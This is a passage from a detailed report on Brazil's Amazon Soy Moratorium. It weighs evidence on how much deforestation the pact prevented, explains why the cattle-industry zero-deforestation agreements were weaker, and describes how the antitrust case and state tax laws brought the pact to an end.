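The same interviewee said the government did not have to sign the pact, but that its active opposition could become a problem. *Brazil agencies' battle over Soy Moratorium intensifies* (Santiago, 2025) reports that by September 2025 the Environment Ministry and CADE, Brazil's competition authority, openly disagreed about whether the pact was legitimate. By then, Mato Grosso had already passed the tax law that would drive the traders out.

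## What the Soy Moratorium did to deforestation

Yearly deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon fell by 84% between 2004 and 2012. Government enforcement explains much of this decline, so the figure alone does not measure the moratorium's effect. There is strong evidence that growers largely stopped turning forest directly into soy fields, and fairly good evidence that the moratorium reduced total deforestation. Estimates of how much clearing moved elsewhere vary widely.

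### Fewer soy fields on new clearings

Before the moratorium, nearly 30% of the Amazon's new soy area came directly from forest. Afterwards the share was about 1%, according to Holly Gibbs, who led the study *Brazil's Soy Moratorium*, in the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Study shows Brazil's Soy Moratorium still needed to preserve Amazon* (2015). The share later rose somewhat. Rajão, Valdiones and colleagues (2026) calculate in *End of the Soy Moratorium puts 13 million hectares in the Amazon at risk* that 4% of the 6 million hectares of soy that growers added by 2024 was on former forest.

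If the old 30% share had continued, those 6 million hectares would have included 1.8 million hectares of forest. At 4%, they included about 240,000. The difference is nearly 1.6 million hectares, but the pact may have saved less forest than that, because when a grower plants soy on old pasture instead of clearing forest, someone else may clear that forest for cattle.

Kastens and colleagues measured how much newly cleared land in Mato Grosso became soy. Before the pact, an average of 9.4% of cleared land was growing soy one to five years after it was cleared. After the pact, the average was 3.9%. The rate of clearing also fell to less than a fifth of its earlier level. Together, the two changes imply that the area going from forest to soy within a few years fell by more than 90%.

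The state's deforestation fell from 9,312 square kilometers in the last crop year before the pact to 2,457 in the next. Soy occupied too little of the cleared land to explain the drop directly, though the timing is suggestive. Even nine years after clearing, only about 18% of the land was growing soy. If growers had stopped all of this conversion and nothing else had changed, deforestation would have fallen by less than a fifth, but it fell by nearly three-quarters.

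The pact could still have had a larger effect by reducing the resale value of cleared land. Before 2006, a rancher who cleared forest could expect to sell the pasture to a soy grower one day. Once the traders permanently barred soy from new clearings, newly cleared pasture was worth less, so the pact may have deterred clearing by people who never meant to grow soy. A before-and-after comparison can't show how large this effect was, because government policy and soy prices were changing at the same time.

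### Comparing land inside and outside the pact

*Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation* is the most careful attempt to isolate the pact's effect. Heilmayr and colleagues laid a grid of points two kilometers apart over the farming frontier and used satellite maps to record whether and when each point lost its forest between 2002 and 2016. Their main analysis covers 279,360 points in the Legal Amazon, which also includes part of the Cerrado.

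The pact's clear limits made a comparison possible. It began in 2006, applied only in the Amazon biome and covered only soy. The table shows how fast forest was lost on land suitable for soy.

| Soy-suitable land | Yearly forest loss before the pact | Yearly forest loss, 2006–2016 | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon biome | 3.2% | 1.1% | –2.1 |
| Cerrado inside the Legal Amazon | 2.7% | 1.3% | –1.4 |
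| Cerrado outside the Legal Amazon | 2.8% | 2.0% | –0.8 |

The yearly rate fell by 2.1 points in the Amazon biome and by about 1.4 points in the neighboring Cerrado, where the pact did not apply. Soy prices and government enforcement could have slowed clearing in both places, so the researchers subtracted the Cerrado's fall from the Amazon's, leaving about 0.7 points.

Some of this remainder might come from a change that affected the whole rainforest but not the Cerrado, such as closer public attention to the Amazon. Heilmayr and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on land unsuitable for soy. There, the Amazon's rate fell by only 0.13 points more than the Cerrado's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Subtracting this as well leaves roughly 0.57 points. Economists call the method a triple difference:

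effect = (change on Amazon soy land – change on Cerrado soy land) – (change on other Amazon land – change on other Cerrado land)

The full statistical model fits all the points together and adjusts for economic and physical conditions. It gives a slightly larger effect of 0.66 percentage points a year, with a margin of error of 0.32.

To estimate how much forest the pact saved, the researchers added the 0.66 percentage points back to each year's actual deforestation rate, which raises the average from 1.1% to nearly 1.8%. They then calculated how much forest would have been lost at the higher rates. They estimate that between 2006 and 2016 the pact reduced deforestation on soy-suitable land by 35 ± 16%, saving 18,000 ± 9,000 square kilometers of forest (1.8 ± 0.9 million hectares).

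The 35% covers all clearing on soy-suitable land near the frontier, including clearing for pasture. It doesn't mean that deforestation fell by 35% across the whole Amazon. It also doesn't refer only to clearing for soy, as Bouças (2026) reports in *End of soy moratorium could add 1.4m hectares to Amazon deforestation*.

### Was it really government policy?

The federal plan against deforestation (PPCDAm) covered the whole Legal Amazon, including the Cerrado comparison land, so much of its effect should cancel out in the comparison. To check this, Heilmayr and colleagues added Cerrado land outside the Legal Amazon. After the plan began in 2004, deforestation fell by 0.46 points more inside the Legal Amazon than outside it. There was then a further significant fall in deforestation on soy-suitable land in the rainforest after 2006. The pact's estimated effect also remained when the researchers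 accounted for public monitoring, the 2008 credit rule and the list of priority municipalities.

The method would still give a wrong estimate if another policy affected soy land in the Amazon more than it affected both ranching land there and soy land in the Cerrado. The credit rule could be one such policy, because it applied only in the Amazon biome and may have affected soy growers and ranchers differently. The study's checks make this problem less likely but can't rule it out.

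The pact also seems to have worked only where traders could find out who had broken it. In Mato Grosso and Pará, the study found no clear reduction where the Soy Working Group did not monitor and owners had not joined the land registry. With both monitoring and registration, yearly deforestation fell by 1.53 points. Registration outside the pact's reach had no detectable effect, so the threat of losing buyers appears to have mattered. However, the group monitored the municipalities with the most soy, where the pact should have had the largest effect anyway.

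Between 2002 and 2016, the yearly deforestation rate on soy-suitable land in the Amazon fell by 2.6 percentage points. The moratorium accounts for 0.66 points of that decline, or about a quarter, so other causes explain most of it, even on the land where the moratorium mattered most.

### Looking for the displaced clearing

Heilmayr and colleagues found no significant rise in deforestation in the places where the pact could have pushed growers and ranchers. These were the Cerrado near its border with the Amazon biome, the unmonitored parts of the Amazon, and land that never became soy, including land within soy farms.

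When the researchers examined Mato Grosso alone, they found significant leakage into the Cerrado near the border. Deforestation fell slightly elsewhere along the border, so the average showed no effect. But Mato Grosso grew most of the Amazon's soy, which makes the leakage there more worrying than the average suggests.

Kuschnig, Crespo Cuaresma and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial spillover effects from agriculture drive deforestation in Mato Grosso, Brazil*, also found signs of displacement. They studied all 141 municipalities in Mato Grosso from 2006 to 2017, using a model in which farming in one municipality could affect forest in its neighbors. Cropland had no clear effect on deforestation in its own municipality, but municipalities near a lot of cropland lost more forest. This is what would happen if soy growers took over pasture and the displaced ranchers cleared forest in neighboring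 municipalities.

The size of the effect is hard to believe, though. In the study's model, weakening cropland's effect on neighboring municipalities by just 10% would have prevented about three-quarters of the state's deforestation in 2017. The study also doesn't estimate what would have happened in Mato Grosso without the pact. Soy growers displace ranchers with or without a moratorium, so the result is better evidence that soy still causes clearing indirectly than that the pact increased that clearing.

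### A trade model of leakage

Comparisons between nearby places can't detect leakage to distant regions or other countries. Villoria and colleagues tried to estimate this leakage with an economic model of world farming, trade and land use that divides Brazil's land by biome.

The first simulation covered 2011 to 2016 without the pact. The second was the same, except that farmers could not convert forest in Amazon municipalities where the pact's signatories handled at least 75% of soy exports. In this second simulation, farmland became more expensive because less new land was available there, which gave people elsewhere more reason to clear forest. Higher crop prices also encouraged production in other countries.

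In the model, the pact prevented 409,000 hectares of deforestation in the restricted municipalities. Extra clearing elsewhere in Brazil offset 53% of that, so the country's net saving was 194,000 hectares. Most of this extra clearing was in parts of the Amazon where the signatories' market share was too low for the rule to apply. Clearing in other countries also rose by about 13,000 hectares, which reduced the worldwide saving to about 180,000.

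The moratorium pushed little deforestation into other countries because Brazil's main competitor for Chinese buyers is the United States, where farmers could grow more soy on existing farmland. The same would not be true of palm oil, because oil palm grows where rainforest does.

This displaced clearing was simulated rather than observed, and the leakage rate depends on assumptions about how easily land changes use and how much farmers respond to prices. Villoria and colleagues varied these assumptions and the 75% threshold, and still found a net reduction in deforestation worldwide. The simulation also stopped all conversion of forest to farmland in the restricted municipalities, whereas the actual pact applied only to soy.

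### Why the two totals differ tenfold

| | Heilmayr and colleagues | Villoria and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Comparison of satellite records | Economic model |
| Period | 2006–2016 | 2011–2016 |
| Forest saved, before leakage | 1.8 million hectares | 409,000 hectares |
| Average per year | About 180,000 hectares | 82,000 hectares |
| Forest saved worldwide, after leakage | No estimate | 180,000 hectares |

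Much of the difference between Heilmayr's 1.8 million hectares and Villoria's 180,000 comes from the periods they cover and how they treat leakage. Heilmayr's study covers twice as many years, and subtracting leakage reduces Villoria's total by a factor of about 2.3. After adjusting for both, Heilmayr's estimate of the forest saved each year is about 2.2 times Villoria's. Villoria's annual figure before leakage, 82,000 hectares, is only slightly below the bottom of Heilmayr's range, about 90,000.

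Several things could explain the remaining difference. The model's rule covered only 10% of Brazil's forest, while Heilmayr and colleagues looked for an effect on all soy-suitable land near the frontier. By 2011, deforestation was already much lower, so the pact had less to prevent. The model also often underestimates changes in land use, partly because it can't capture local problems such as insecure property rights. It may therefore miss much of the speculative clearing that the pact discouraged.

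On the other hand, Heilmayr's estimate could be too high. If the pact displaced some clearing onto the study's comparison land, deforestation there would have increased, making the pact look more effective than it was. The study found no sign of this, but its tests could have missed a small increase spread over a large area.

Applying the model's leakage rate to Heilmayr's total gives a rough combined estimate. Leakage would cancel about 56% of the saving, leaving some 800,000 hectares saved worldwide over ten years. This mixes two methods and two periods, so it indicates only the likely scale. But even with heavy leakage, the pact probably saved a substantial area of forest.

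### The Cerrado

Rigorous evidence that the pact moved soy into the Cerrado savanna was lacking, according to PROFOR (2018), a forest program at the World Bank. New soy fields there aren't enough to show such leakage, because growers were expanding in the Cerrado before 2006 and would have continued without the pact. PROFOR also mentions Brazilian growers moving to Bolivia, but doesn't estimate the effect.

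Heilmayr and colleagues later tested whether soy clearing had shifted into the Cerrado, looking at several parts of it, including some far from the Amazon. In each part, deforestation after 2006 fell at least as much on soy-suitable land as on unsuitable land. This is evidence against a large shift, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one, because clearing on soy-suitable land might have fallen even further without the pact.

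The Cerrado still lost a great deal of vegetation that a similar pact might have protected, but estimates of how much differ widely. Villoria and colleagues calculate that if traders had carried out all their existing promises there, they would have saved about 8,000 hectares a year between 2011 and 2016. Their estimate assumes that such promises work only where committed companies dominate the market. Earlier modeling by Aline Soterroni and others projected savings of about 120,000 hectares a year from 2020 to 2050 if every buyer in the region followed the pact.

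When Heilmayr and colleagues wrote in 2020, companies with zero-deforestation commitments accounted for less than half of the Cerrado's soy exports. Landowners there can also legally clear much more native vegetation than in the Amazon, so they would lose more from a ban. But according to the Nature-based Solutions Initiative's *Science vs politics* (2026), Soterroni's research shows that Brazil could extend the pact to the Cerrado and still meet demand for its soy until 2050.

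### Why the pact cost so little

When the pact began, the Amazon had 9.7 to 15 million hectares of cleared land suitable for soy, far more than the 6 million hectares of soy that growers added by 2024. Soy production in the Amazon rose from 4.9 million tonnes in 2006 to 17.2 million in 2019, according to the Bren School, Heilmayr's department at the University of California, Santa Barbara.

The pact therefore redirected the industry's growth without halting it. Rausch and colleagues estimate that in 2024 existing soy farms still had another 1.7 million hectares they could plant under the pact, enough to increase the soy area by nearly 20%.

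Growers also used their existing fields more intensively. Kastens and colleagues found that soy area in Mato Grosso grew 2.4-fold between 2001 and 2014, while the area of commercial crops harvested from soy land, counting second crops, grew 3.5-fold. The second crop was usually corn, so planting it didn't increase the soy harvest, but it let farmers earn more without clearing forest.

Few soy farmers gave up land they could have cleared legally. Rausch and Gibbs (2021), in *The Low Opportunity Costs of the Amazon Soy Moratorium*, found that only 1% of about 14,000 soy farms had soy-suitable forest that could be cleared legally. The pact did bar soy from about 739,000 hectares that owners had cleared legally after 2008, but most of this land was on properties that didn't grow soy.

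Rajão and colleagues give a less favorable estimate of 835,000 hectares of native vegetation on soy properties beyond what the Forest Code required. Rausch and colleagues estimated 60,000 hectares of legally clearable forest. The larger figure includes every property with more than one hectare of soy, which probably explains part of the difference, but it still equals only about a tenth of the Amazon's soy area.

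Rausch and colleagues also found no systematic difference between average soy prices in the Amazon and in nearby areas outside the pact, which suggests that most farmers did not lose income through lower prices. But a minority of farms could have lost income without noticeably changing the average, and Rajão and colleagues report that blocked growers usually had to accept lower prices from smaller traders or cooperatives.

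### A projection without the pact

Rausch and colleagues estimate that the end of the pact will cause 1.4 ± 0.67 million hectares of additional deforestation over ten years, about 17% of the area the Brazilian Amazon lost in the past decade. This would emit about 745 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, similar to Canada's annual emissions.

*The Rise and Fall of Brazil's Soy Moratorium*, an earlier manuscript by Rausch, Reis and colleagues, explains the calculation. The researchers found that about 23 million hectares of soy-suitable forest remained within 300 kilometers of the biome's border. Such forest disappeared at about 0.65% a year between 2014 and 2024, and they assumed this rate would continue if the pact survived. To estimate the rate without the pact, they added the 0.66 percentage points from Heilmayr's study, which doubles it to about 1.3%.

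An extra 0.66% of 23 million hectares is about 150,000 hectares in the first year. The extra clearing then falls slightly each year as the forest shrinks, and totals about 1.4 million hectares over ten years.

The published margin of error is a little under half the estimate, almost the same proportion as in Heilmayr's study. It therefore seems to reflect little beyond the statistical uncertainty in the original 0.66 points, and doesn't seem to cover the possibility that the pact's effect had changed since 2016.

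Heilmayr and colleagues found that the pact reduced deforestation on this type of land by 35%. Adding the same 0.66 percentage points to today's lower rate assumes that the pact was recently preventing about half of the deforestation there. If it was still preventing 35%, the rate without it would rise only to about 1%, and the extra loss over ten years would be about 750,000 hectares, barely inside the published range.

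The projection also assumes that the pact's effect disappears immediately. Most of the companies that left still have their own promises to reduce deforestation, which may preserve some of the effect. The estimate also doesn't subtract leakage. If the pact had been pushing some clearing elsewhere, ending it should reduce clearing there. Other omissions could make the estimate too low, such as the Amazon's growing biofuel industry, which the researchers mention.

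The 13 million hectares in the title of Rajão and colleagues' brief refers to all the native vegetation on the Amazon's soy properties. The owners can't legally clear most of that vegetation, so the figure is not a competing forecast.

Aprosoja, the soy growers' association, told Bouças that the projection was flawed because it included illegal deforestation, even though Brazil had not relaxed its environmental laws. The objection is weak because the pact mostly penalized clearing that was already illegal. The association also pointed to a recent fall in deforestation alerts. But deforestation can fall for other reasons and still be higher than it would have been under the pact, which is the comparison the projection makes.

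Tiago Reis of WWF-Brazil and Cristiane Mazzetti of Greenpeace Brazil, two of the projection's six authors, work for organizations that helped run the pact. Both organizations also defended it before the Supreme Court, and WWF-Switzerland funded the research. The authors disclosed these connections and published their data and code, so others can check the calculation. But Rausch and Gibbs also co-wrote the 2020 study that supplied the 0.66 points, and Heilmayr advised on the new method. The projection extends their earlier estimate, so it is not independent confirmation of that estimate.

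## Why the cattle agreements were weaker than the soy pact

Most land cleared in the Amazon becomes pasture, so even a perfect soy rule would not have stopped most deforestation. In 2009 Greenpeace ran a similar campaign on beef and leather and won promises from the largest meatpackers, the companies that own slaughterhouses. The promises changed which ranches those companies bought from directly. But most cattle move through several ranches before slaughter, and for more than a decade the companies routinely checked only the last one.

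### The 2009 campaign and the lawsuits

Greenpeace's *Slaughtering the Amazon* (2009), published on 1 June after a three-year investigation, reported that four of the five largest beef exporters, including JBS, Marfrig and Bertin, had bought cattle from ranchers linked to forced labor. Because cattle also supply leather, the targets extended well beyond food companies. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Brazil* (2009) names Nike, Gucci and BMW as well as Tesco and Carrefour.

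Federal prosecutors in Pará were putting pressure on the same supply chain. They sued ranchers who had cleared forest illegally and the slaughterhouses that bought from them, and used the threat of litigation to persuade Brazilian retailers to boycott those slaughterhouses (Gibbs, Munger and colleagues, 2015, *Did Ranchers and Slaughterhouses Respond to Zero-Deforestation Agreements in the Brazilian Amazon?*). The retailers' boycott mattered because one by foreign brands would not have affected companies that sold only in Brazil.

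Meatpackers in Pará began signing legal settlements with the prosecutors in July. JBS accepted Greenpeace's terms in late September, after Bertin and Marfrig, according to Meatinfo's *JBS commits to Amazon deforestation moratorium* (2009). In October those three and Minerva signed a joint agreement with Greenpeace, about four months after its report. JBS bought Bertin the same year, which left three signatories.

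| | Agreement with Greenpeace | Settlements with prosecutors |
|---|---|---|
| Cattle it bars | From ranches with any new clearing | From ranches with illegal clearing |
| Cutoff date | October 2009 | July 2008 |
| Signatories | The largest meatpackers | Individual companies, large and small |
| Enforcement | Independent audits and the threat of another campaign | Legally binding, with audits for the prosecutors |

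Both also bar cattle from unregistered ranches, indigenous land and ranches that use forced labor.

The difference between banning all clearing and banning only illegal clearing matters less than it seems to, because only 6% of the properties in a later study of Mato Grosso and Pará had enough forest left in 2008 for the owner to clear any of it legally. The more important difference is that prosecutors can take a company to court for breaking its settlement.

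On paper, both agreements also covered indirect suppliers. Greenpeace's *How JBS is still Slaughtering the Amazon* explains that the companies had two years to prove they were not buying, even indirectly, from ranches with new clearing. They missed that deadline by a wide margin. Zu Ermgassen and colleagues note that Minerva and others did not announce until 2020 that they would extend their monitoring to indirect suppliers.

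### From the birth ranch to the slaughterhouse

The average animal passes through three ranches. One breeds calves, another rears them and a third fattens them for slaughter, though some ranches do more than one of these jobs.

Suppose a fattening ranch buys 100 young cattle from each of six other ranches, one of which has recently cleared forest. The fattening ranch has not recently cleared any forest itself. The slaughterhouse compares the fattening ranch's boundaries with the deforestation map, finds nothing wrong and buys all 600 animals.

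In Brazil, moving cattle between ranches requires an animal transport permit (GTA), which officials use to control disease. The permit records where a batch came from and where it went, but it doesn't identify individual animals. If 100 cattle from ranches that had cleared forest were mixed with 500 from ranches that hadn't, a slaughterhouse with every permit still couldn't tell them apart, so it would have to accept or refuse all 600. With ear tags, it could refuse only the 100.

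Ranchers can also exploit the gap by fattening cattle on cleared land and moving them to a clean ranch just before the sale, a practice called cattle laundering. Ranchers told Gibbs, Munger and colleagues that it was common and that nothing in the agreements prohibited it. "The cows are not embargoed, only the land" was a typical comment.

In *Brazil's cattle supply chain is contaminated with deforestation*, Gibbs, Skidmore and colleagues took four million transport records from Mato Grosso and Pará for 2013 to 2018 and matched as many ranches as they could to property maps. They found about 921,000 hectares of clearing between 2009 and 2017 in the supply chains of companies with agreements.

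Only 19% of that clearing was on the ranches the companies monitored, which sold directly to the slaughterhouses. Another 34% was on indirect suppliers' ranches. The remaining 47% was on other properties with the same owners, which never appeared in the transport records. Some of those properties may have had no cattle, but following the permits back to the birth ranch would still have missed any that did.

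The study also links 80% of the cattle these companies slaughtered to deforestation. That figure counts all 600 animals in the example above. By the study's numbers, ranches with clearing supplied about 27% of the cattle, roughly half directly and half through a ranch without clearing. The lower figure better reflects how many animals came from cleared land, although it leaves out ranches further back in the supply chain.

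### How JBS changed its suppliers

Gibbs, Munger and colleagues studied four JBS slaughterhouses in southeastern Pará that handled 30% of the state's slaughter. They obtained records of nearly 55,000 purchases between October 2008 and December 2013 and located the ranch for 79% of them.

In 2009, 36% of the ranches supplying JBS had recent deforestation. By 2013, only 4% did. Clearing was falling across the region, so part of this drop would have happened anyway. The researchers tested whether clearing on a ranch changed the chance that JBS would buy from it, controlling for regional trends and fixed differences between ranches. Before the agreements, clearing made no difference. By 2013, recent clearing cut the chance of a purchase by about half, well short of a complete ban.

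The agreements also got ranchers to register their land. Pará had required registration since 2006, yet only 2% of JBS's purchases came from registered ranches when the company signed with Greenpeace. The share was 96% by the end of 2013. In interviews with 56 JBS suppliers, 85% said they had registered so they could sell to the company.

It is less clear that ranchers cut down less forest as a result. Forest covered an average of 15% of the land on JBS's new suppliers' ranches, compared with 21% on ranches that stopped supplying it. About a third of the new suppliers had almost no forest left. To some extent, JBS seems to have replaced ranches that could still clear forest with ranches that had already cleared theirs.

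### Did the agreements save forest?

*Forest conservation effects of Brazil's zero deforestation cattle agreements undermined by leakage* (Alix-Garcia and Gibbs, 2017), the first large test of the agreements, found that by the end of 2014 they had made no average difference to forest cover around the signatories' plants. The study used differences in when the agreements reached each slaughterhouse, which arose partly because signatories bought plants from other companies. The agreements had prevented about 6% of deforestation on properties that registered early, but forest loss rose by a similar amount on properties that registered later. Some clearing seems to have moved to land the companies couldn't monitor, a problem known as leakage.

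*Can companies end deforestation?* (Levy, 2022) found that zero-deforestation commitments reduced clearing in municipalities where the companies that had made them held a high share of the cattle market. Across the Amazon parts of Pará, Rondônia and Mato Grosso, the commitments prevented 7,000 ± 4,000 square kilometers of deforestation between 2010 and 2018, a reduction of 15 ± 8%. The result, which Levy and others published in 2023, refers to the Greenpeace agreement and to deforestation for cattle, according to the University of Cambridge's *Cattle herd in the Amazon*.

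Levy estimates that if every company had adopted an effective commitment, deforestation would have been lower by 24,000 ± 13,000 square kilometers, or 50 ± 28%. That estimate extrapolates far beyond what had happened in Pará. The Greenpeace signatories had only 26% of the state's market, according to the 2023 study as quoted by Re Soil Foundation (2023).

Both studies may be right. If an agreement works only where its signatories dominate the market, its average effect around all their plants could be close to zero.

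The newest estimates are less encouraging. In *Deforestation-focused policies do not reduce degradation in the Brazilian Amazon*, Cammelli, Gibbs and colleagues (2026) compared changes in municipalities after each policy took effect with changes in municipalities it had not reached. The Greenpeace agreement appeared to reduce deforestation, but the effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for land-use trends. The settlements had a significant effect only in the short term. The Soy Moratorium's effect was the largest and most robust, although it was limited to municipalities that grew soy.

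Cammelli and colleagues argue that their method may understate the Greenpeace agreement's effect, because the companies were expanding in places with high deforestation. They also found that timber extraction rose where the agreement applied, possibly because ranchers moved money and labor into logging. The cattle agreements probably saved some forest, but less than the soy pact did. Levy's central estimate is well under half of the 18,000 square kilometers that Heilmayr and colleagues attribute to the moratorium over a similar period, even though cattle occupy far more of the cleared land.

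### Why soy was easier

According to Oberthür, Brazil has about 2.4 million cattle ranches, ten times its number of soy farms, and three-quarters of the ranches have fewer than 50 animals. Soy fields also stay in place, and most beans don't need to pass through another farm. zu Ermgassen and colleagues found that large exporters of live cattle got 94–99% of their animals through indirect supply chains, a far larger share than for soy.

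The meatpackers also controlled less of the market. JBS, Marfrig and Minerva bought about half of the cattle slaughtered in the Amazon when they set up their monitoring, compared with the soy signatories' 90% share. Each meatpacker ran its own system, and other slaughterhouses had none, so the industry had no shared list like the soy traders'. A rancher whom JBS turned away could often sell to another plant nearby.

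Foreign customers also mattered less for beef than for soy. More than 70% of Brazil's beef stays in the country, according to *Halting the expansion of pasture in the Brazilian Amazon* by zu Ermgassen, Adami and colleagues. Zero-deforestation commitments covered 82% of the beef exported from the Amazon but missed much of the beef Brazilians ate.

Finally, some ranchers care more about the land than the beef. Putting cattle on a clearing is a cheap way to claim public forest, and these ranchers may make most of their profit by selling the land. Losing JBS as a buyer would do little to discourage them.

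### The companies' difficulties

Prosecutors found problems with 32% of the cattle JBS bought in Pará between January 2018 and June 2019 (300,913 of 940,617). JBS rejected the auditors' criteria for counting violations and said the true rate was much lower, according to IHU (2021), a Brazilian university institute's news service.

Meatpackers have a stronger excuse for not tracing indirect suppliers: they often lack the records. Public access to transport data has shrunk since Brazil passed a data protection law in 2018. Even with access, matching a transport permit to a property is difficult. Pará requires permits to include the ranch's land registry number, but only 20% did by 2024, according to the state's animal health agency.

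Companies that buy cattle also have little influence over ranchers, who rarely sign long-term contracts. A slaughterhouse that signs a settlement takes on legal risk and closer scrutiny than competitors that don't sign. These obstacles are real, but the largest companies promised in 2009 to overcome them, and they had considerable power to demand records from anyone who wanted to sell to them.

### The latest audits

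Prosecutors started publishing audits in Pará in 2018. A company could pass the first audit with up to 30% of its cattle breaking the rules, but the limit is now 4%. The audits spread to four more states in 2023 (Amigos da Terra, *De Olho no TAC*, 2025) and later to Tocantins.

The federal prosecution service (MPF) released its newest results in August 2026. Its *3º Ciclo Unificado de Auditorias do TAC da Carne na Amazônia* (2026) covers purchases from 2023 and 2024. Prosecutors ran an automatic check of purchases by companies that did not submit an audit.

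| State | Companies audited | Their share of cattle for slaughter or export | Irregular cattle, audited companies | Irregular cattle, unaudited companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pará | 14 of 54 | 89% | 5.4% | 33.0% (signatories), 35.9% (others) |
| Mato Grosso | 13 of 14 | 82% | 4.6% | 39.0% |
| Amazonas | 5 of 23 | 39% | 41.1% | 49.2% |
| Acre | 2 of 13 | 33% | 24.1% | 67.6% |

In Pará, companies that had signed a settlement but skipped the audit did hardly better than companies that had never signed. The automatic check may be stricter than an auditor's review, but both groups faced the same check, so signing alone seems to have achieved very little. JBS, which auditors have checked in every cycle, reduced its rate in the state from 32% to 2.3%.

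Audited companies now handle nearly as large a share of Pará's cattle as the soy pact's signatories handled of Amazon soy, so incomplete coverage is no longer the main weakness there, though it still is in Acre and Amazonas. But the audits examine only direct purchases, so a company can get a perfect score and still buy many animals born on cleared land. In Mato Grosso, 71% of the irregular cattle in the sample failed a productivity test, which flags ranches that sell more animals than their land could plausibly support, a possible sign of laundering.

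Meatpackers also still buy some cattle directly from recently deforested ranches. The environmental campaign group Mighty Earth (2026) used transport permits to show that two JBS plants in Pará bought cattle from Fazenda Jaguari in October and November 2025. The government's DETER alerts had shown 1,063 hectares of fire-related deforestation on the ranch on 9 September, weeks before the first sale.

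### Plans to trace the whole herd

Pará's government pledged in 2023 to trace every animal in the state by 2026. The federal government has since announced a national system for tracking individual cattle on a much longer schedule. Mongabay's *EU bill and new green policies spur progress on Brazil's cattle tracking* (2023) reports that even the main farm lobby, the Brazilian Agriculture and Livestock Confederation, has proposed its own tracking model. Some experts preferred to begin by cross-checking transport permits against the land registry, which would be quicker than tagging the herd but could not tell animals apart once they had mixed.

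Prosecutors are also preparing to enforce the part of the settlements that covers indirect suppliers, which companies have neglected since 2009. At the August 2026 meeting, they set aside time to explain a rule for these suppliers and how ranchers should prepare for it. Prosecutors could sensibly start with the biggest fattening ranches. Gibbs, Skidmore and colleagues found that 5% of direct suppliers, 1,488 ranches, sold nearly 60% of the cattle that signatories slaughtered, and that each of these ranches bought from an average of 26 others a year.

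Banks may have more influence than foreign customers over slaughterhouses that sell only in Brazil, because these companies may still need loans. Starting in 2025, a rule from the Brazilian Federation of Banks requires slaughterhouses to trace both direct and indirect suppliers to get credit.

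## How tax laws and an antitrust case ended the Soy Moratorium

Soy growers complained to CADE, Brazil's competition authority, that the traders in the Soy Moratorium were running a cartel, and several states passed laws denying tax benefits to companies in the pact. The traders left in January 2026, when Mato Grosso's law took effect. The Supreme Court later stopped the antitrust case and found the pact constitutional, but it let the tax laws stand, which makes the pact expensive to revive.

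### The farmers' case

The farmers' main complaint was that traders punished them for doing what the law allowed. An owner who got a permit and cleared no more than the 20% of a property allowed by the Forest Code had met Brazil's legal requirements, but most of the region's buyers still refused the soy. Rodrigo Bressane, legal manager of Mato Grosso's farm federation, Famato, argues in AgriBrasilis' *Soy Moratorium Restricts Market Access for Those Complying With the Forest Code* (2026) that private agreements should not replace Brazil's democratically made rules.

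Bressane accepts that a company may set its own buying policy. Famato objects when companies with a large share of the market adopt the same policy together, because growers then have to meet it to sell their crop at all. Growers also had little say in the rule, while European customers had a seat on the Soy Working Group.

The pact caused law-abiding owners a real but fairly small loss. By Rausch and colleagues' figures, it barred 739,000 hectares of legally cleared land, equal to a little under a tenth of the Amazon's soy area in 2024.

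ABIOVE found that 97% of the deforestation on blocked farms was unauthorized, but this figure doesn't show how many people who obeyed the law were affected by the pact. The list of blocked farms left out anyone who cleared forest legally and then kept cattle there, knowing that no large trader would buy soy from the land.

Because the pact cost established soy farms so little, Rausch and colleagues suspect that some of the opposition came from people who profit from opening new farmland, and they may well be right. But Bressane's objection is about who should make the rule, so it would apply even if the rule had affected only a few farms.

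### When a joint refusal to buy is a cartel

Competition law generally lets a company choose its suppliers. But if rivals agree that none of them will buy from a farmer, the farmer can no longer use competition between them to get a better deal. Lawyers call this a group boycott. It does more harm when its members control more of the market, and the moratorium's signatories controlled about 90%.

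A speaker at a Senate hearing in May 2026 said CADE treated the pact as a cartel because the traders imposed purchasing conditions and shut out some suppliers (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2026). Brazil's competition law covers agreements that could limit competition, even if they have not done so yet, so CADE did not have to prove that farmers had received lower prices.

Shared information adds to the suspicion. Companies that know where their rivals buy, how much and at what price can avoid bidding against one another and quickly notice if one of them breaks the agreement. The pact's signatories had a legitimate reason to check on one another, but a cartel trying to hold down prices would also need to check on its members.

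There is little sign that the traders held down prices. Rausch and colleagues concluded that the traders had not used the pact to fix prices, because farm prices were similar inside and outside its area. But this comparison would not detect anything that lowered prices in both areas, which is possible because some of the same large traders probably buy in both. It also provides little evidence about the harm to individual farmers whose crops the signatories refused.

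The traders' best defence was that the pact benefited the public more than it harmed farmers. To win with this defence, they would probably have had to show that the pact saved forest, that they could not have saved that forest by acting separately, and that the pact restricted competition no more than necessary.

Repórter Brasil's *Estudo opõe ruralistas e ambientalistas no STF* (2026) describes a study, backed by soy growers, that disputed the first point and argued that the pact had no proven environmental effect. The satellite comparison by Heilmayr and colleagues is good evidence that the pact did have an effect. The traders also had a strong argument on the second point, because a farmer refused by one trader could have sold to another.

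It is harder to say whether the pact went further than necessary. Roughly three-quarters of the soy it blocked came from land that met the cutoff date, so CADE could reasonably have asked whether a narrower rule would have worked. But a narrower rule would have been a weaker deterrent and harder to apply.

Another difficulty was that Amazon farmers bore the cost of the pact, while the benefits of standing forest are spread worldwide. Competition authorities usually weigh costs and benefits within the market concerned, which includes the farmers' costs but excludes most of the benefits. The federal government still supported the pact, and a paper on its website, gov.br, describes it as an important instrument for the government's plans to control deforestation.

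### CADE's order

Aprosoja, the soy growers' association, prompted the antitrust investigation in December 2024, according to Mongabay's *Brazilian court restores Amazon soy moratorium for now* (2025). In August 2025, Alexandre Barreto de Souza, general superintendent of the antitrust regulator CADE, called for a full investigation and gave the traders ten days to suspend the moratorium or face heavy fines (Mano, *Brazil regulator suspends soy moratorium, orders probe of exporters*, Reuters, 2025). A federal court blocked the order later that month.

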